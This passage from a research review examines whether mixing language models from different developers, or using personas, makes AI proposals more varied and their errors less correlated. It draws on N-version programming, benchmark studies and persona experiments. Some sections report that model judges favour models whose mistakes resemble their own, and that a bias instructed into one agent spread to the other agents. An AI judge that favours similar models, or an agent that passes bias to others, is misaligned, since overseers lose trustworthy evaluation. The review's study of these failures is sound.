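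The figure of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also hard to interpret. If the models were completely indistinguishable, a random draw of 50 answers from the pool would contain about

$$25\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^{50}\right) \approx 22$$

different models. Eight lies between this and the value of one for models that never overlap. Nobody has measured the figure for 25 authors known to be different, so it can't show how serious the overlap is.

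Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training, because min-p sampling barely reduced it. The critics replied that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, and that prompting does increase it. They tested five rewordings across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the effective number of dimensions that the answers occupied, a measure closely related to the Vendi Score, from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models pooled. The same measure applied to the 15 models' average answers rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, so the prompt increased the variety within each model more than the differences between models.

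The rewordings may not have produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which was not a statistically significant increase. The most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%, but the share of answers too unusual or unclear to classify doubled. The critics did not test whether the quality of the answers declined.

Neither side had human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' preference for that comparison might accurately reflect human writing. The critics tried to collect human answers to three requests online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They concluded that the published evidence does not settle whether the hivemind exists. In a revised version from October 2026, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated requests are not a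 matched baseline.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested people as well as models, though with simpler requests. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. One was the Alternative Uses Task, which Moon and colleagues also used. In another, respondents write a chain of words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers embedded each respondent's whole answer and averaged the cosine distance between pairs of respondents.

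| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people when judged one at a time, but as a group they were much more alike than people were on all three tests.

Differences in format explain part of this gap. Models tend to write longer phrases than people, which can make their answers look more alike. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the first test, the gap halved but remained large, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Crowd workers might also have used chatbots, which would make the human answers look less varied than they are. Wenger and Kenett removed suspicious respondents and checked the rest against data collected in person before chatbots were common, and the results were broadly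 similar.

Five Llama models, all from Meta, were on average about as far apart as models from different developers (0.441 against 0.445). The comparison was too small to detect a modest difference, but it gives no sign that mixing companies adds much variety. A prompt telling all the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised the distance on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure. Asking for bland and unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the similarity may come from how models answer without special instructions.

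*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models from more than 20 laboratories 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. Because one-word answers either match or don't, the study needed no embeddings and avoided the dispute over thresholds. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

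For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of the first example people gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of different answers was 2.2 for the models, counting one vote per model, and 8.9 for people.

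The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave a single word. Many of the shared categories also have an obvious typical member. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, so using students is unlikely to explain the gap.

The models rarely gave answers that would be strange to a person, since 92% of their votes went to something that at least one person had also said. But they lost the range of answers below the most common one. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of people named, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange, even though all of these models can talk about oranges. A hospital plan that one nurse in seven would suggest first could be missing from a large pool of models in the same way.

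Asking each model to avoid the obvious answer may only lead them all to the same second choice. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. If a manager asks seven models for an unconventional plan, some of them will probably suggest the same one.

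Models from different companies still differed somewhat in their less common answers, even though their most common answers mostly coincided. Parikh compared the less common answers that models shared and found that, for 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, the closest match was a model from the same family. About 43 would be expected if relatives shared only a general tendency toward common or rare answers.

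### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models from different providers released at around the same time. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The decline appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different random choice of model to represent each provider.

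The larger decline needs some caution because the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control its length. Wenger and Kenett found slightly lower distances with a prompt that produced longer answers, so a change in how much models write could explain some of the trend. Each model also answered each request only once.

Parikh found a less consistent pattern. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, while several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. Across six major providers, the trend largely disappeared when Parikh compared models of similar size. Models from different companies may still be converging, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they are already alike.

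### Why models from different developers converge

The cause of this likeness determines whether a designer can reduce it by choosing different models. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, as the share of Common Crawl in Dolma illustrates. If the likeness comes from that text, adding another company's model won't remove it.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from base models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three of them, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, complete metaphors on five topics. With a plain opening, the images varied, and time could be a rubber band or a worm. When they put an assistant's phrase, "Sure! Happy to help", before the same opening, each model's answers concentrated on one image. The table gives that image and its share of 100 answers.

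| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Models from three developers agreed on two of the five topics before any of them were trained to follow instructions. On hope, they chose different objects with nearly the same meaning. Nostalgia is the exception, which suggests that the strength of the agreement depends on the topic.

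Fortier and colleagues also tested whether instruction training could introduce a preference. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other topics, and it developed favourite images for most of the five topics. They then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the model's existing favourite, that image rose to 48–92% of answers, but when it used the sixth most common image, that image's share was 1–12%. A deliberately odd example, in which time was a sandwich, had no effect until the researchers repeated it five to seven times. The instruction data mostly strengthened existing preferences, but the experiment used one small model and about a thousand examples, whereas a developer's training set can contain millions.

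Models seem to learn in pretraining which example people treat as typical, rather than simply which word is most frequent. In Parikh's census, the most popular answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in written English, yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Neither Parikh nor Fortier and colleagues can yet explain how models learn what is typical.

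The preference becomes much stronger when a model learns to imitate example answers. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the panel's favourite answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on example answers, and was 57% after preference training and reinforcement learning. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer in the requested form. To separate this effect from the preference itself, Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

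Learning from another model's outputs is a second possible cause, since several developers may use the same few models to write their training examples. The evidence is circumstantial. Parikh tracked the word "serendipity" through OLMo's training. The 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after learning from example answers the model gave it 14% of the time. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples, but in those that taught the model to use software tools, it was the word that a made-up random-word generator returned most often. It looks as if OLMo picked up the word from another model, but a smaller OLMo model never produced it at any stage. Patel and colleagues could not control for this kind of copying, so they cannot tell how much of their trend it explains.

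Training on similar preference data could also make models more alike. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and many answers were about equally good on average. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well in these cases. If different developers' reward models score the same answers higher where people have no clear preference, preference training could make their models converge. Jiang and colleagues did not test that step, and Fortier and colleagues found that training after the imitation stage made answers only modestly more similar. The requests with the most uniform answers after the imitation stage still had the most uniform answers after the later training.

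The argument that shared benchmarks contribute to the similarity is mostly about incentives. Developers compete on many of the same public tests, and most of those tests have one right answer, so offering a second good answer doesn't raise a model's score. This could explain why nobody corrects the narrowing, but none of these studies compares models tuned to different benchmarks.

Choices after pretraining still change how conventional a model is. Parikh scored each answer by how rare it was among the other models' answers. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. Two DeepSeek models built from the same base scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, which makes the second model's answers about a third as likely as the first's. Of 25 models whose reasoning users can switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first, and the average score fell from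 2.10 bits to 1.54.

A designer could therefore look for models with unusual further training, or switch off reasoning when collecting first ideas. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual model in the census, with 32% of its answers given by no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers by hand and found 15 valid. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" as a kind of weather.

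## Whether varied proposers make independent mistakes

A hospital manager may know how similar several models' proposals look and still not know how often all the models will miss the same danger. Suppose the danger is that patients who go home early will come back sicker, and that each of three models misses dangers of this kind 20% of the time. If they miss them independently, all three do so in $0.2^3$ = 0.8% of cases. If their misses tend to coincide, the figure can be much higher, up to 20%.

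### How much overlap costs

A correlation puts the overlap between two proposers on a scale. If each misses with probability $p$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p - p^2},$$

which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two always miss together. With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, both miss in 12% of cases instead of 4%.

Going from two proposers to three takes a further assumption, because the same overlap between pairs can go with different overlaps among three. The beta-binomial model assumes that each case has its own chance of a miss, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the proposers then miss independently with that chance. With $a = p(1-\rho)/\rho$ and $b = (1-p)(1-\rho)/\rho$, it gives

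$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{a+k}{a+b+k}.$$

In the example $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, so the chance that all three proposers miss is $\frac{0.2}{1} \times \frac{1.2}{2} \times \frac{2.2}{3} = 0.088$, or 8.8%. This is eleven times the chance for independent proposers. The table gives the same calculation for larger sets, with each proposer still missing 20% of the time.

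| Correlation | All of 3 miss | All of 5 miss | All of 10 miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten proposers are only slightly less likely to all miss than two independent ones, which would both miss 4% of the time. Making the proposers more accurate helps about as much as making them less similar. Three proposers at that correlation all miss 8.8% of the time. Halving the correlation lowers this to 4.2%, and halving each proposer's miss rate lowers it to 3.9%.

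All three proposers can miss together more often than the table shows. If their errors overlap because every proposer shares one gap, as with fine-tuned variants of one base model, then with the same 20% miss rate and the same correlation of 0.5, all three can miss 11.2% of the time, and adding more proposers never brings that figure below 11.1%. A designer who has measured only pairs can't tell this case from the one in the table.

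### Why separate work still fails together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system takes the majority's output. The system should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently, and engineers once assumed that versions written by separate teams would.

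Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why it doesn't. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so on any one input their failures are independent. Over the whole range of inputs, however,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

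The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, doubt that this ever happens. Programmers can fail on the same inputs without talking to one another, sharing a textbook or copying code, because some inputs are hard for most people. One programmer's failure suggests that the input is one of these.

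Suppose the real cause of delay is easy to see at 80% of hospitals, where a proposer overlooks it 5% of the time, and hard to see at the other 20%, where a proposer overlooks it 80% of the time. Each proposer then misses the cause at 20% of hospitals overall. Two proposers both miss it at $0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 13\%$ of hospitals. Independence would give 4%, and the other 9 points are the variance in the miss rate across hospitals. Three proposers all miss it at 10.3% of hospitals.

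Shared mistakes harm majority voting more than they harm choosing among plans. If three proposers each missed 20% of the time independently, a majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time. In the example with easy and hard hospitals, a majority is wrong 18.5% of the time, hardly better than one proposer. This is because voting raises the failure rate at the hard hospitals from 80% to about 90%. Judges who choose among plans avoid this if they recognise a good plan when the set contains one.

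Popov and Littlewood also describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller, who let the teams use different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulty of an input under methods A and B, the variance gives way to a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

If cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence. Say model A does badly at the fifth of hospitals with full wards, and model B at a different fifth with slow laboratories. If each misses 80% in its bad fifth and 5% elsewhere, both miss 1.75% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice. Still, the formula implies that a designer should look for a second model that is strong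 on the cases where the first is weak.

### Programs written separately, by people and by coding agents

The best-known experiment on the subject is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it. The program checked simulated radar data against 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

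Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, although their individual failure rates imply fewer than one such test under independence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

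Programs from the two universities shared faults. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but the two comparisons can give different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs. About half of all faults occurred in at least two programs.

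Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They wrote that N-version programming may still work, though less well than the independence calculation predicts. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had misdescribed their work.

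Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They made 69 attempts using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

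Mixing vendors reduced the overlap in errors only a little. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same coding tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

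When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two sound partners outvote it, so the average overstates how widely voting helped. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs. The share of versions with no failures is a fairer measure of the gain, and it rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups.

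Shape of Code counted 424 to 426 shared failures per language, slightly more than the paper's 419. The post also warns against concluding from the agents' low error rates that they outperform human programmers, because later studies with people found far fewer errors than the 1986 study did.

### Language models that share wrong answers

Studies of language models mostly use multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, called HELM. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

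On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and having the same architecture (underlying design) added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more on the Hugging Face questions and about 13.5 points more on HELM, where a shared developer added only 2.2. On HELM, then, two strong models from different companies are less independent than two average models from the same company.

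Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. The models' deviations from the person's ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation is probably due to the person's own mistakes, since each one appears in every model's deviation.

None of these rates is the one the manager needs. They describe how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, whereas a set of proposals is useless whenever all the proposers fail, in the same way or in different ways. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate they are:

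$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The chance agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the real pair, each spreading its errors evenly over the wrong options. $\kappa_p$ adjusts for chance agreement because two highly accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right. For example, if two unrelated models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they are both right on 64% of the questions and share a wrong answer on another $0.2 \times 0.2 \times \frac{1}{3} = 1.3\%$, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If the real pair agrees on 80% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is $(0.80 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653)$, or about 0.42.

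Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in more capable groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 others, and each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it stayed between 0.35 and 0.65 after they accounted for each model's accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore still accept errors it would have made itself.

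Some of the apparent overlap comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test that Goel and colleagues also used. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or several options were correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and every pair of models shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. But faulty questions should make up a larger share of a very accurate model's mistakes, so they may explain a little of the trend with capability.

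*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models from a dozen developers on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance baseline, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is 100% whenever only one model fails, and random choice among the wrong options would give 67% on average when two fail.

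If the 15 models had succeeded independently, they would all have been right on about three questions and all wrong on none. In fact, they were all right on 95 and all wrong on five, the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts when questions differ in difficulty. Independent models with these accuracies would have reached about 98% by majority vote. The actual vote reached 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

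Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The five questions that every model missed were mostly unfair or odd. One depended on a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous, and two had a correct answer of the form "both" or "none of these". This is encouraging for a set of proposals, since the right answer was nearly always among them. But with four options and 15 models, some will be right by luck, and a judge would have to recognise the right answer among confident wrong ones.

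### Shared security flaws in generated code

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines the security flaws that several agents together fail to remove from code, which is closer to a plan than a multiple-choice answer is. One agent wrote a program, and four reviewers, one each for security, speed, correctness and readability, scored it and suggested changes. The writer revised the program over five rounds. In all 280 tasks, a careless program would be easy to attack, and an automatic checker looked for known types of flaw.

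The reviewers reduced the total number of flaws by up to half. But certain types survived, and some became more common from round to round among programs that the reviewers considered ready to use. One was forwarding visitors to any web address that appears in a link, which lets a criminal send them to a fake site. Another was copying users' text unchecked into the activity log, which lets an attacker forge entries. Many of these flaws appeared in systems built on different companies' models.

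Ganesh and colleagues ran every system ten times with new random seeds, which changed the wording and structure of the programs but left the same types of flaw. They also assigned writing and reviewing to different models, trying all six pairings of three models, and the flaws persisted.

Unlike a panel of separate proposers, this setup had only one writer, and the reviewers saw one another's scores and comments after each round. Their scores then moved closer together, in most settings to half the original variance or less. In a parallel experiment on hiring, a single reviewer instructed to favour some ethnic groups biased the others too, and the bias remained after those instructions were removed. The study shows that mixing models didn't protect a system whose members talk to each other. It is weaker evidence about models that each write a plan alone, but it gives a designer a good reason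 to collect every proposal before showing any proposer what the others wrote.

### The case that different training separates errors

Singer and Garzino Demo expect much more from mixing models. They argue that a model trained mainly on legal texts would connect ideas differently from one trained on biology, and that models with different internal designs should make different kinds of mistakes. As alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, they mention state-space models such as Mamba and systems that combine a neural network with formal logic. They think a logic-based system would probably not invent a fact just because its words commonly occur together, as a transformer can.

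This argument is based on how the systems work. No experiment supports it, and there is already some evidence against one of its examples. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make mistakes more varied. The argument about data is harder to dismiss because almost no tested models have the distinct training data it describes. The models on public leaderboards learned from broad, overlapping collections of web text, so their shared mistakes don't show that a model trained on hospital records would make the same ones.

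There are hints that models trained on different data have different weak spots. In Bradley's comparison, one of the two most unusual models was DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had specialised in computer code. In Chang and colleagues' study of safety failures, described in the section on fine-tuned versions, different pretraining data lowered the correlation, but only slightly. Littlewood and Miller's formula shows that large gains are possible in principle, but the evidence does not yet include a pair of models shown to have different weak spots.

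*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) seemed to show separately trained models noticing different problems. Ten models from different developers read the 1,490 lines of standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one after another, and listed anything that looked wrong. They reported 116 problems. Kimi K2.5 concentrated on ways to waste money and computing resources, Grok 4.1 on gaps in the permissions, and GLM 4.7 on damage to stored data. The sixth model added only five findings, but the seventh added 20.

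In March 2026 Mason took this as evidence that different models find different kinds of fault. A corrected version in October reduced the claim to a hypothesis. Each model after the first had received the earlier findings and an instruction not to repeat them, so even the same model run ten times would have had to look for different faults. Mason never ran that control, which by the paper's estimate would cost less than a dollar. Nobody recorded whether each finding was real, so some of the variety may consist of false alarms. Without the control, the study is not evidence for or against mixing models.

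### From multiple-choice questions to plans

Multiple-choice tests could overstate or understate how similar models' errors would be when they write plans. They exaggerate agreement on wrong answers because there are only a few to choose from, and an examiner has usually written one of them to be tempting. Hospital plans can fail in many ways, so two bad ones will seldom match word for word.

Multiple-choice questions hide omissions because they always list the right answer. A model may well choose full wards when asked whether emergency department crowding comes from slow triage, full wards, late laboratory results or too few chairs, but write about triage when asked for a plan without that list. When models share a blind spot in planning, they often all leave out an idea that they would choose from a list, and a test that supplies the idea can't detect the omission.

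The Colombian benchmark also asked for written answers, which allows a partial comparison with multiple choice. Models ranked in nearly the same order on both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but their written scores were far lower. No model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness in writing, and only about half the legal provisions that the models cited were right. Multiple-choice results therefore seem to predict how models rank on written answers, but not how often they fail. Manrique and colleagues did not measure whether the written answers failed together.

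Programming is the closest comparison we have between multiple-choice questions and plans. A program has no menu of answers, and its author has to think of every case, as a planner does. Programs written by different people failed together far more often than chance would predict, and so did programs written by different coding agents. It is therefore reasonable to expect plans to share oversights too, though no study gives a figure for the size of this effect that a hospital could use.

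The programming studies also point to a cause of shared mistakes that leaderboards cannot reveal. All the programmers worked from one specification, and Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguous passage about angles. For a set of proposers, the manager's request is the specification. If it wrongly describes the problem as slow triage, models from five companies will all start from that mistake. Wording the request in several ways, or giving the proposers last month's bed figures without an interpretation, takes little effort and removes a source of error that no choice of models can.

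### A test with planted dangers

A direct test would count the dangers that each proposer's plans miss. The experimenter writes a few hundred case files, each describing a hospital and its problem, and plants one serious danger in each. For example, a table in one file might show that a ward discharges patients who live alone and that a third of them return within a week. A plan to discharge patients earlier would then be unsafe unless it arranged home visits. Experts who did not write the files check that each danger matters and that a competent planner could find it. The experimenter also tests the proposers on matching files without the dangers, to identify any that warn about everything.

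Every proposer then writes a plan for every file without seeing the others' plans. Graders who don't know which model wrote which plan mark whether it avoids the danger or points it out, using criteria fixed beforehand. If the graders are models, people should check a sample of their marks, because Goel and colleagues found that model judges favor models similar to themselves. The experimenter can then calculate how often every proposer in a set missed the same danger and compare that rate with the product of their individual miss rates.

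The comparison must include the control that Mason's study lacked. It should test three plans from different companies' models against three plans from the best of those models, and against three plans from that same model using different personas. Otherwise, an improvement might come only from having three plans instead of one.

The number of files needed depends on the question. If three proposers each miss 20%, all three would miss about two of 200 files if their errors were independent and about 18 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a difference that is easy to detect. Distinguishing a pool that misses 8.8% from one that misses 6% would take about a thousand files.

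The files that every proposer failed are worth reading one by one. Some will be unfair, like the Colombian question about a missing document, and should be thrown out. The others show what the whole pool misses, which is more useful to a designer than the average. If the proposers always leave out what happens to patients after they leave, the pool needs a proposer with knowledge of home care, which a fourth general model is unlikely to have.

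Experimenters can plant only the dangers they have thought of. If they share a blind spot with the models, perhaps because both learned from the same literature, none of the planted dangers will reveal it. Real cases can partly make up for this. An experimenter could collect hospital plans that failed for a reason nobody foresaw, choose those whose failure came to light only after the models' training ended, and give the proposers the facts that were available at the start. Such cases are scarce, and experts would have to judge for each one whether those facts were enough to identify the danger.

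## Direct comparisons of personas, mixed models and both

A designer with time for only one improvement to a set of proposers has to choose between giving one model several personas and adding other companies' models. A clean test would compare four pools, using one model or several, each with and without personas. Every pool would produce the same number of proposals, and the single model would be the best one in the mixed pool. Five studies from 2026 come close enough to this design to be useful, but their results conflict, mainly because the researchers scored different things.

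### Accuracy in four kinds of pool

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the channel count $K^*$, built all four pools in February 2026. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, science, logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each pool had 2 to 16 agents that answered separately and then voted. The personas included "a careful logician" and "an expert mathematician".

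Averaged over the benchmarks, the best accuracy at any pool size was 65.5% for identical agents, 66.0% for agents with different personas, 71.5% for agents with different models and 76.9% for agents that differed in both. When the agents debated for four rounds before answering, the figures were 65.5%, 66.1%, 71.3% and 77.4%. Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7%, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%.

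Personas and mixed models each helped more when combined with the other. Personas added half a point to single-model pools but more than 5 points to the mixed pool. Mixing models added 6 points without personas and nearly 11 with them. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to complementary evidence, but they did not isolate why the two changes work better together.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain. A second table in the paper lists the mixed pools' accuracy on each benchmark, and averaging its rows gives a peak of 73.7% without personas and 78.5% with them. Both figures are about 2 points higher than in the first table, which the paper does not explain. The ranking of the pools and the gap of about 5 points between the two mixed pools stay the same.

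The baseline is a more serious problem, because the figures for single-model pools are averages over three runs, one for each model. A mixed pool can therefore beat the average without beating the best single model. On Formal Logic, with 16 voters and personas, Llama scored 54.8%, Qwen 50.0% and Mistral 41.3%, an average of 48.7%. The mixed pool scored 54.0%, 5 points above the average but one question short of Llama. The test seems to have had 126 questions, since every score is a multiple of 1/126. With 8 or 12 voters, the mixed pool beat the best single model by 3 to 4 points.

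Persona prompts can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to variety. Yang and colleagues gave the Formal Logic questions to OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Two voters scored 0% without personas and 36% with them. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The 0% score suggests that the scoring program could not read the format of the model's answers, and that the longer prompts happened to fix this.

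### Spread and accuracy on the same questions

Yang and colleagues measured both variety and accuracy on ARC, the set of school science questions. Their measure of variety, $K^*$, is the Vendi Score under another name, computed from the full text of the agents' reasoning. With voting, $K^*$ was 1.20 and accuracy was 81.3% when the agents had neither personas nor mixed models. Personas alone gave 1.35 and 81.5%, mixed models alone gave 1.25 and 83.8%, and both together gave 1.52 and 87.5%.

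Yang and colleagues write that $K^*$ increases consistently with each level of diversity, from no diversity through personas and mixed models to both, but in their table it falls from 1.35 with personas to 1.25 with mixed models. They use $K^*$ to explain accuracy, yet the persona pool had the higher $K^*$ and was less accurate than the mixed-model pool. In the debates, personas raised $K^*$ by the same amount while accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%.

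ARC also seems to have had 126 questions, so the 2.5 points that mixed models added amount to about three questions, and the 0.2 points from personas to less than one. The gain from mixed models is more convincing across all seven benchmarks than on ARC alone.

Across all the experiments, $K^*$ predicted accuracy only weakly, with a correlation of 0.40 under one embedding model and 0.23 under another. $K^*$ computed over the correct answers alone predicted accuracy better, but that version requires an answer key.

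Personas raise $K^*$ without raising accuracy, probably because the embedding covers the whole argument while the vote counts only the final answer. A logician and a mathematician can explain a science question in different terms and both choose option B.

### Spread where there is no right answer

Accuracy is not a meaningful measure for requests with many good answers. Nguyen and colleagues studied two such tasks in November 2026: writing a one-sentence hypothesis to explain an odd observation, and writing a story of three to five sentences that included three given words. In most of their experiments, people and models worked together, but in one arrangement the AI wrote the answer alone.

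For that arrangement they compared three groups of answers. The first came from Qwen3-235B without personas, and the second from the same model with personas from a public collection, such as a fan of crime novels who lives in Washington. The third came from five models, including Qwen3-235B, all with personas. The score is the average dissimilarity between answers, again as a share of the human level.

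For hypotheses, personas added 0.24 to Qwen's score, and mixing in the other four models then added 0.20. For stories, the gains were 0.31 and 0.15. Personas accounted for a little over half of the total gain for hypotheses and two thirds of it for stories.

The study has no group that mixed models without personas. The 0.20 and 0.15 are what mixing adds once personas are already in use, and mixing might add more or less on its own. Yang and colleagues found that personas added about ten times as much to a mixed pool as to a single model, so the order in which the two are added can matter a great deal.

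The gain attributed to mixing may also include something else. In a pool of $m$ models that contribute equally, two answers drawn at random have the average dissimilarity

$$D_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{m}\,\bar W + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\bar B,$$

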